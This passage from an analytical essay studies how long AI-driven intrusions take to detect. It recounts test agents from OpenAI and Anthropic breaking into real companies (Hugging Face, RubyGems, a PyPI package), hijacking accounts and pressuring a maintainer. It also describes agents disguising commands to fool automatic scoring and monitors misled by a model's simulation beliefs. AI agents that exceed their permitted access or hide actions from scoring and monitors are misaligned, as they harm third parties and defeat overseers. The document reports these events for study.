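On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI led responders to its test agents. The alert concerned newer activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys in the agents' files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same attack.

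Without the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they could eventually have made the connection themselves.

### The delay for each observer

The table counts from 8 May for the activity inside OpenAI and from 9 July for the attack on Hugging Face. The last row covers earlier activity on Hugging Face that an outside researcher reported in September.

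| Observer | What they recognised | Activity began | Date recognised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team at OpenAI | Agents leaving notes and reaching the internet | 8 May | About 26 May | About 18 days |
| On-call responders at OpenAI | Agents scanning the internal network | 8 May | 27 June | 50 days |
| Incident responders at OpenAI | A takeover of Artifactory | 8 May | 5 July | 58 days |
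| Hugging Face | A break-in | 9 July | 13 to 16 July | 4 to 7 days |
| The public | An AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face | 9 July | 16 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI | Its own agents' role in the break-in | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| Outside researcher | Earlier use of Hugging Face accounts | 13 May | About 10 September | About 120 days |

The first three delays would each be 18 days longer if counted from 20 April. If the count began on 26 May, the date of the first successful use of Artifactory to reach the internet, the first delay would be close to zero. OpenAI's staff noticed some of the activity quickly, but another 40 days passed before anyone took Artifactory offline.

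Hugging Face took four to seven days to notice the intrusion, compared with a median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases. The delay was two to five days if the count starts on 11 July, when agents first extracted data from its servers. Hundreds of agents are easier to notice than one careful intruder, and Hugging Face had unusually good detection tools.

The evidence is stronger for July than for May and June. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see the company's report before it published it. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

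### Older cases that outsiders found

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, outside researchers found several earlier incidents. 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report about Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher in the table's last row. He found that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. Two outside experts agreed that the activity was consistent with what was known about OpenAI's agents.

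OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May in its August report and told Hugging Face privately. That report describes an agent using one exposed access key to look for a file, which is less than Wiedermann-Moeller found. There is no evidence that the probing led to a break-in. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that it was part of the July attack, according to 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026).

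Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this behaviour in May. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But its staff saw agents misbehaving in late May and again in June, and the tests continued, so noticing the probing might not have prevented the attack.

An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, shows how long it can take to recognise that an AI is behind an attack, even when the victim notices the attack at once. On 11 May the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, according to its *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. By the next day the RubyGems team had paused new sign-ups and announced the attack. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time that it was unclear what the attackers were trying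 to steal.

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced packages from the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, but he was more convinced by their similarity to earlier activity that OpenAI had confirmed was its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. The agents could still have attacked RubyGems while carrying out benign tasks.

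The attack was noticed within about a day, but nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI's agents for 123 days. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of the link from the outside researchers. Anyone counting AI-driven attacks that summer would have left out this well-known attack on a major software library.

The agents had also tried to use a flaw in RubyGems that was unknown at the time. Others later found it independently, and RubyGems published a security notice about it on 22 July, 72 days after the attack. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had stolen any keys.

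Some of the affected sites had few people who might have noticed the activity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further unauthorised activity that the same researchers found.

Investigators often used one discovery to make another. On 11 September, the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found web links that agents had used to store pieces of code. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the founders and other researchers followed millions of links and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from the July break-in.

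These links had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link-shortening services but did not know about these links. It said the code duplicated material it already had, so the discovery did not reveal another break-in. Still, a lot of evidence had remained public while both companies and their outside advisers investigated.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also led Anthropic to check its own tests. The check began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three intrusions, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

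In each case Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and had been told that it had no internet access. The test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet by mistake. The three intrusions were quite different:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs, it stole passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
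- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, whose other systems Claude then entered with stolen passwords.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to discover that an AI model had published it.

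The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. The intrusion had gone unnoticed for at least six months and possibly almost eight.

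Anthropic then searched far more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

| Search | What it covered | Intrusions found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | 3 |
| August | Transcripts that the July search had missed | 1 more |
| Wider search | About 481 million transcripts | The same 4, and no others as severe |

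Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search led to intrusions, or about 1 in 23,500. A rate like this usually can't be calculated for deliberate attacks, because data on the number of occasions when an attack could have happened is missing. The 1 in 23,500 figure is not a base rate for AI misuse, or even for laboratory accidents in general, because the same faulty test produced four of the six runs and the rate depends on how many test environments someone has accidentally connected to the internet.

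The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accurately stated in February that no start-to-finish attacks had been reported, but in the fourth intrusion, Claude had broken into real systems in January. Whether this counts as such an attack depends on the definition, because Claude was following instructions to attack a fictional target. But it shows that an AI-driven intrusion had already happened without anyone knowing.

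### What the delays measure

Anthropic found the three intrusions within a day of starting to look, so the delay of about three months mostly reflects when it decided to search. If OpenAI had disclosed its incident in October, the same intrusions might have gone unnoticed for six months, and without any disclosure they might have gone unnoticed for years. These delays are therefore lower bounds on how long the intrusions would have remained undetected without a special search.

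Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so almost all of the delay in finding the intrusions came after they had ended. They could be found only because records had been stored. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, a search on 23 July would have reached back to 24 April and missed the January intrusion.

Most victims of deliberate attacks and most investigators do not have such complete records. Even in the OpenAI case, 15 US state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its evidence, according to 凤凰网.

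### How much the victims noticed

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached knew about the break-in, but two cases are weak evidence about victims in general. Even if 60 percent of such victims noticed an intrusion, there would be a 16 percent chance that neither of two victims would notice.

Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed their attackers within days, but those attackers were far more conspicuous than Anthropic's models. One case involved thousands of actions, and the other a large number of malicious packages. Anthropic's models mostly worked alone and got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. A company with such weaknesses is less likely to have good monitoring, so the companies that are easiest to attack may often be the least likely to notice.

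Of these four victims, only Hugging Face recognised the attacker as an AI without outside help. Four cases are too few to estimate how often victims do this, particularly as Hugging Face is an AI company.

### What a search can miss

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only about the places searched and the kinds of activity it can detect. In July, a search of 141,006 runs found three intrusions, which could easily have been mistaken for a complete count. It missed a fourth because nobody had realised that the transcripts containing it belonged in the search.

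The wider search found all four known intrusions again, which suggests that it works fairly well. If it could detect only half of such cases, it would have had a 6 percent chance of finding all four, so its detection rate is unlikely to be much below half. At a rate of 60 or 70 percent, it could still have missed a few intrusions. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, which made the test easier and would make a capture-recapture estimate based on the two searches unreliable.

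All four intrusions also came from tests built by the same company, in which Claude had been told to attack something. They provide little evidence about whether the search would find subtler misbehaviour, such as an agent slowly copying data during ordinary programming work.

A search can also go wrong if it relies on an AI to interpret what another AI did. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other cases but missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because Claude's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It later said that it should not have made such a strong claim based on Claude's own statements.

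The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation attempts it had observed affected the logs that its monitors receive, but the two findings may concern different records. The disguises that Wijk and colleagues saw were small in scale and meant to fool the automatic scoring system, not people, but an agent could use the same trick to hide an intrusion.

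A laboratory's search may not cover tests that other organisations run. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's count of four does not include this incident, probably because the institute ran the test.

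Other laboratories may also have had intrusions in old tests that they have not yet searched.

### Whether public products are better monitored

These delays may be a poor guide to AI misuse because the tests ran without many of the protections, such as filters and monitoring, that someone using a commercial model to break into a company would normally face. Laboratories switch off safeguards in hacking tests to measure the most a model can do.

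OpenAI ran its production checks on records of the incident in which agents breached Hugging Face. Auto-review, a feature in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Models were also less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

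Anthropic got broadly similar results for its first three intrusions. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a separate check on autonomous actions would have blocked two of them.

This is a good reason to expect shorter delays when someone misuses a well-monitored commercial model. But both companies tested their protections on attacks they had already studied, and an attacker who knows about the protections can try to avoid them. Anthropic may have taken months to catch GTG-1002, whose operators had misled Claude about their purpose.

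An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it let the test continue. The company has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Misuse of a monitored commercial model would probably be noticed sooner than the intrusions in these laboratory cases, which went unnoticed for several months. An attack that uses a downloaded model may go unnoticed for longer, because no laboratory has a transcript of it to search.

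## Judging a claim that something has not yet been observed

Anthropic could state that it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found four intrusions, but most public statements about what AI systems have not yet done include no such figures. A *warning-sign claim* is a statement that some harmful use or behaviour of AI has, or has not yet, been seen in the world. When the claim is that something has not been seen, its value depends on exactly what that something is, who looked for it, where, over what period, and how likely they were to see it.

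### Making a vague claim precise

In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, described how attackers were using AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, wrote that nobody had yet "widely observed" fully agentic, mass-scale AI attacks in the wild. The table compares this statement with a more precise claim from an invented incident-response firm, using invented figures.

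| Part of the claim | Google, April 2026 | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| What nobody saw | "Fully agentic, mass-scale" attacks | Break-ins in which an AI system went from first entry to data theft with no human instructions |
| Who looked | Not stated, presumably Google's analysts | The firm's investigators |
| Where | "In the wild" | 400 break-ins at clients in Europe and North America |
| Over what period | Not stated | 1 January to 31 August 2026 |
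| How likely they were to see it | Not stated | They recognised 12 of 20 staged cases |

The precise version allows a bound. If the investigators recognised every such case, the rule of three would put the share of AI-run break-ins at no more than 3/400, or 0.75 percent. At a recognition rate of 60 percent, the bound is 3/(400 × 0.6), or 1.25 percent. Twenty staged cases are not many, and the true recognition rate could be as low as 36 percent, which would raise the bound to about 2 percent. The firm could then write:

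"We investigated 400 break-ins between January and August 2026 and found none run by an AI alone. At most about 2 percent of break-ins like these were run by an AI alone."

Another firm could show this is wrong by re-examining the same 400 cases and finding 20 AI-run ones. The bound covers only break-ins that lead a client to call the firm, so it gives no information about thefts that victims never noticed.

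Google's April statement is much harder to refute, because an analyst who has seen three such attacks could still truthfully say they are not "widely observed".

Google can see AI-driven attacks better than most observers because it can draw on Mandiant's investigations and its own platforms. But Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the attack tools of late 2026 "trade stealth for velocity" and that Google's analysts expect later ones to be stealthier. Finding no attacks in 2027 could therefore be weaker evidence that none occurred than finding none in 2026, even if the same people look in the same places.

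### "First" means first noticed

Claims that something has happened for the first time depend on the same details. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an AI-built zero-day exploit. Larsen summarised the finding for Google's team in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* with the words "for the first time, we have identified". This wording covers only what Google's analysts had found, so attackers may have done the same thing earlier.

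Google's November report on exploit_agent is more ambiguous. Its analysts wrote that they had identified attackers automating the discovery and use of flaws without a human "for the first time". This could mean either that the analysts had never seen this before or that no attacker had done it before. Three days later, The Jerusalem Post adopted the second reading in *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

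The first operation that someone notices may not be the first that began. Suppose two operations begin d days apart and their detection delays are exponential with mean m. The chance that someone notices the later one first is

½ × e^(−d/m).

If two operations begin 30 days apart and the median delay before an operation is noticed is 14 days, the chance that the later one is noticed first is 11 percent. With a median delay of 122 days, it is 42 percent. The chance is higher still with more than two operations, because any of the later ones could be noticed before the earliest.

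The date of a "first" is therefore only the latest date by which the activity must have begun.

### What Google reported in April, September and November

The April and November statements describe different things. The April statement was about attacks that were both fully agentic and mass-scale. exploit_agent meets the first condition, but Google has not disclosed how many organisations it successfully attacked. Even if it met both conditions, one attack would not make such attacks "widely observed".

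Other attackers came closer to the second condition. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print-management software. The campaign began within days of two flaws being made public and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits, but that does not mean AI ran the campaign.

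The six-hour credential theft is another partial match. SecurityBrief Asia describes it as a mass campaign, but Google did not consider it fully autonomous. If the theft was equally likely to have happened on any day from April to June, there is a 31 percent chance that it had happened by 28 April, when Mitchell's article appeared. The public did not learn of it until September.

A statement Google made on 8 September matches the November finding more closely. According to Riley, Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. It announced one 69 days later. Other coverage limited the September statement to zero-days, and exploit_agent used flaws that already had fixes. The November finding made the statement out of date if Riley's broader version is right, but the statement could still hold if it covered only zero-days.

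Nobody has published the date on which exploit_agent began attacking. Markovic reports that Google saw the activity "in the past quarter", but the first attack could have come earlier. A comment in the system's configuration file called it a "pilot", which suggests it was fairly new. But a pilot can run for months, so the attacks may have begun before the September statement or even before the April one.

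Some related activity was already under way by September. Riley reports that one attacker used a modified version of PentAGI, an open-source tool for testing security with AI agents, to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using a similar tool, ARTEX, since at least August. Neither case contradicts the September statement, because there is no evidence that the tools ran whole attacks alone. But the cases show that a new form of attack can begin two or three months before the public learns about it.

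### From "not reported" to "can't"

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made the carefully worded claim that fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks had not been reported. Several summaries strengthened the claim.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* said that AI systems "are not yet executing cyberattacks fully autonomously". This is a claim about what is happening, but the original was only about what people had reported. An article headlined *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* went further and made a claim about what AI can do, although its text quoted the original wording. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* made a similar claim, but only about reliable attacks.

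The stronger claims had some basis. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* describes evidence that models lost track during long attacks and could not recover from simple errors without help. This evidence was probably a better reason to think such attacks were rare than the lack of reports. But evidence about ability goes out of date when better models appear, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems in January.

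The February claim about published reports was accurate when it was made. The claim that AI systems could not carry out such attacks is now out of date, at least for simple attacks on known flaws.

### Claims that still stand

The same report makes a second claim about warning signs, this time on persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's summary, there is little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, though such content is hard to detect.

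That caveat greatly reduces what the lack of evidence can show. The moderators of r/changemyview learned about the Zurich experiment only because the researchers told them. Counting AI-written comments would not settle the claim either, because it is about whether people changed their minds. Riley describes a platform that a commercial contractor is building to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. If it works, it would be evidence of AI content at scale, but someone would still have to measure its effect on readers.

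Another claim concerns whether AI models can help hackers develop "elite exploits", an ability the models may soon have. These exploits can spread between computers without any action by a user, take extensive control of a machine and work against widely used software. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sets the bar for this ability at a quarter of moderately skilled hackers each being able to develop such an exploit alone in three months of full-time work, with access to the best AI models.

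Halstead and Righetti did not think that AI had met this bar, because nobody had publicly released a version of Claude Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking, which others can check. They could not rule out that an unprotected, downloadable model of that quality would meet the bar, so the release of one would be a clear reason to revisit the claim. In surveys they had conducted, the median forecast for reaching the bar was 2031 among experts and 2029 among skilled forecasters. Both surveys predate Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative.

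AI companies make similar claims under their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage dangerous abilities. A company might announce that its tests did not show a model crossing a certain threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how often such tests would miss a crossing. They treat danger as a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. They assume that tests never detect an ability that is not there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

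If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the model gives

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k(y − y\*)),

where y\* is the threshold, y is the system's true level and k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k = 0.5, the tests have a 61 percent chance of missing a system that is one unit past the threshold and a 14 percent chance of missing one that is four units past it. Companies would therefore tend to discover a crossing late. The sensitivity can also fall over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

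In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Treating inconclusive evidence as a reason for caution is easier to defend than treating it as a sign of safety.

### Forecasting questions about reports and about events

The wording of a forecasting question decides which evidence counts. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) covered reports made before 2025. Twenty-nine forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of such a report, and the question resolved as No. This means that nobody had published a qualifying report in time, which doesn't rule out that an AI system had broken into a computer.

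If there are no false reports, the two probabilities are related as follows:

chance of a report by the deadline = chance of the event × chance that someone reports it in time.

Suppose people would report only one in five such break-ins before the deadline. A 5 percent chance of a report would then correspond to a 25 percent chance of a break-in.

According to Willison (2026), Gemini models broke into three companies in May 2026, during a test that the security company Irregular ran for Google. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found passwords or keys in a public code repository. Google confirmed the break-ins months later. The table shows how this delay would affect two questions with a deadline of 30 June.

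| Question | Answer on 1 July | Answer after Google's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone reported by 30 June that Gemini broke into a company? | No | No |
| Has Gemini broken into a company by 30 June? | Apparently not | Yes |

A question about whether the event happened is closer to what most people want to know, but it can be hard to settle. The organisers may have to wait years for late discoveries, and a No is never completely certain. A question about whether the event has been reported can be settled on the day of the deadline, but every undiscovered case then counts as a No.

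Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked about the event itself, an AI gaining access to systems outside its designated environment. At one point the estimate from 16 forecasters was November 2028. Judged by the title alone, the break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 met the condition in January 2026, almost three years before that estimate, although the detailed rules might exclude laboratory tests. The date would still be January even though Anthropic did not find the case until August. If the question were about reports, the date would be the day someone published the case.

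Forecasters can also expect reports too soon. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), forecasters predicted when an AI agent would first be reported to have caused significant real-world harm. Their median forecast was May 2024, and they gave a three-in-four chance of a report by mid-January 2025. If GTG-1002 was the first qualifying case, the report came in November 2025. The forecasters may have expected the harm too early, or earlier harm may have gone unreported.

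Some forecasting questions resolve as Yes only if an event happens and people then recognise AI's role in it. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it resolved as No. A Yes would have required investigators to recognise that an attack had occurred, identify the AI's involvement and convince most other observers. A question from RAND's forecasting initiative, about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure before July 2026, also depended on credible reporting of the AI's role.

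Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves as Yes only if one of four companies announces before 2027 that the files that make up one of its trained models were stolen. A No could mean that no theft occurred, or that the victim didn't notice it or kept quiet. Traders at one point put the chance of a Yes at 41 percent. If a company would notice and announce half of all such thefts in time, that figure would imply an 82 percent chance of a theft.

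The Manifold market *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires findings by official bodies or major news reports about those findings. This strict rule reduces the risk of a Yes based on a rumour, but it makes a late or missing Yes more likely.

### A worked estimate

Anyone making a claim about the total number of AI operations can also state the inputs. Suppose observers have noticed ten autonomous AI operations that began in a 15-month window, roughly the time from Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 to early December 2026. Ten is only an illustration, because no agreed count exists and the result depends on what counts as one operation. Suppose also that the number of new operations doubles every six months and that the delay between an operation's start and its discovery follows an exponential distribution.

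A median delay of 122 days gives a mean of 122/ln 2, or 176 days, which is 5.8 months. The growth rate is ln 2/6, or 0.116 per month. With these values and a 15-month window, the formula for the share noticed so far gives 52 percent, so ten noticed operations imply 10/0.52, or about 19 in all.

The table repeats this for three delays: Mandiant's median for all intrusions, its median for espionage, and RAND's mean lifetime for secret software flaws. The RAND figure is an extreme case, not a realistic estimate for active operations.

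| Detection delay | Share noticed so far | Total if all are eventually noticed | Total if half are never noticed | Further discoveries expected within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day median | 91% | 11 | 22 | 1 |
| 122-day median | 52% | 19 | 38 | 8 |
| 6.9-year mean | 6% | 160 | 320 | 20 |

The final column counts only operations from the original 15 months, and applies if all are eventually noticed.

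These totals may be too low for two reasons. An operation is counted only once someone recognises it as AI-driven, which usually takes longer than noticing an intruder. The median delays also come only from intrusions that someone had already found, which leaves out those still undetected, so the medians are probably too short (an effect called right truncation).

The next table starts from the 122-day case, with a total of 19, and changes one input at a time.

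| Change | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of new operations | 16 |
| Doubling every three months | 24 |
| 14-day median delay | 11 |
| Half of operations never noticed | 38 |
| Nine in ten never noticed | about 190 |

The growth rate makes little difference to the total. The delay before an operation is noticed matters more, particularly if some operations resemble long-kept software secrets, but most of the evidence on network intrusions points to delays of weeks or months. Raising the median delay from 14 to 122 days less than doubles the total. The share of operations that are never noticed matters most, because it can raise the total tenfold or more and cannot be estimated from data on noticed operations.

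Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the 122-day median were exactly right and someone eventually noticed every operation, ten cases noticed so far would be compatible with a total of roughly 12 to 29 operations.

### Two opposite mistakes

With a 122-day median, the ten noticed operations make up only about half of the total. Black Hat MEA called the lack of reported end-to-end attacks "positive news", which is reasonable only to the extent that someone would have reported such attacks. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits.

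The opposite mistake is to use the possibility of hidden cases to justify any number. Someone who assumes that 99 percent of operations are never noticed can correctly calculate a total of more than 1,900 from the same ten cases, but that total comes almost entirely from the assumption. Even the one-half in the table was not measured. Anyone who proposes a higher share needs a reason that does not depend on the missing cases.

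In November 2026 Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, questioned official explanations for a series of technical outages in the United States and Europe. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said he believed that evidence of malicious intent behind some of them would emerge. He may be right, but the lack of such evidence is not a sign that attackers hid it. His prediction would be easier to test if it named particular outages and a date by which the evidence should appear.

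Neither mistake is a safe default for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. An estimate with stated inputs at least shows which missing evidence would change the decision.

### What would lower the estimate

An estimate of hidden operations is useful only if some finding could show that it is too high. Late discoveries provide one test. If the median delay is 122 days, observers should notice about eight more operations from the same 15 months by December 2027. If they keep looking equally hard and find one or none, the estimate of 19 was very probably too high, whereas finding 20 would show that it was too low.

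Published start and detection dates would give an earlier answer. Right truncation shortens the average recorded delay, so the ten noticed operations should average about 18 days if the true median is 14 days, and about 84 days if it is 122. With a true median of 122 days, an average below 30 days would have less than a 1 percent chance. The test works poorly for very long delays, because a true mean of 6.9 years would produce a recorded average of about 124 days, which ten cases could not reliably distinguish from 84.

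Neither test can lower the never-noticed share. Lowering it requires a source of cases that does not depend on victims or AI providers noticing them, such as the attackers' own records. Suppose police seize servers with records of 20 AI-run operations and find that others had already noticed 18 of them. The share noticed so far would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 68 to 99 percent. Ten noticed operations would then imply about 11 in all, and probably no more than 15. These totals could still be too low if groups whose servers are seized are also worse at hiding their attacks.

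Investigators could also re-examine old break-ins that they had attributed to people. If they checked 600 cases for traces of AI agents and found none, at most about 0.5 percent of such cases would be AI-driven, or 1 percent if the search recognised only half of the agents. To make the result convincing, they would first have to test the search on staged attacks, including some by agents that write new code for each victim and run on downloaded models.
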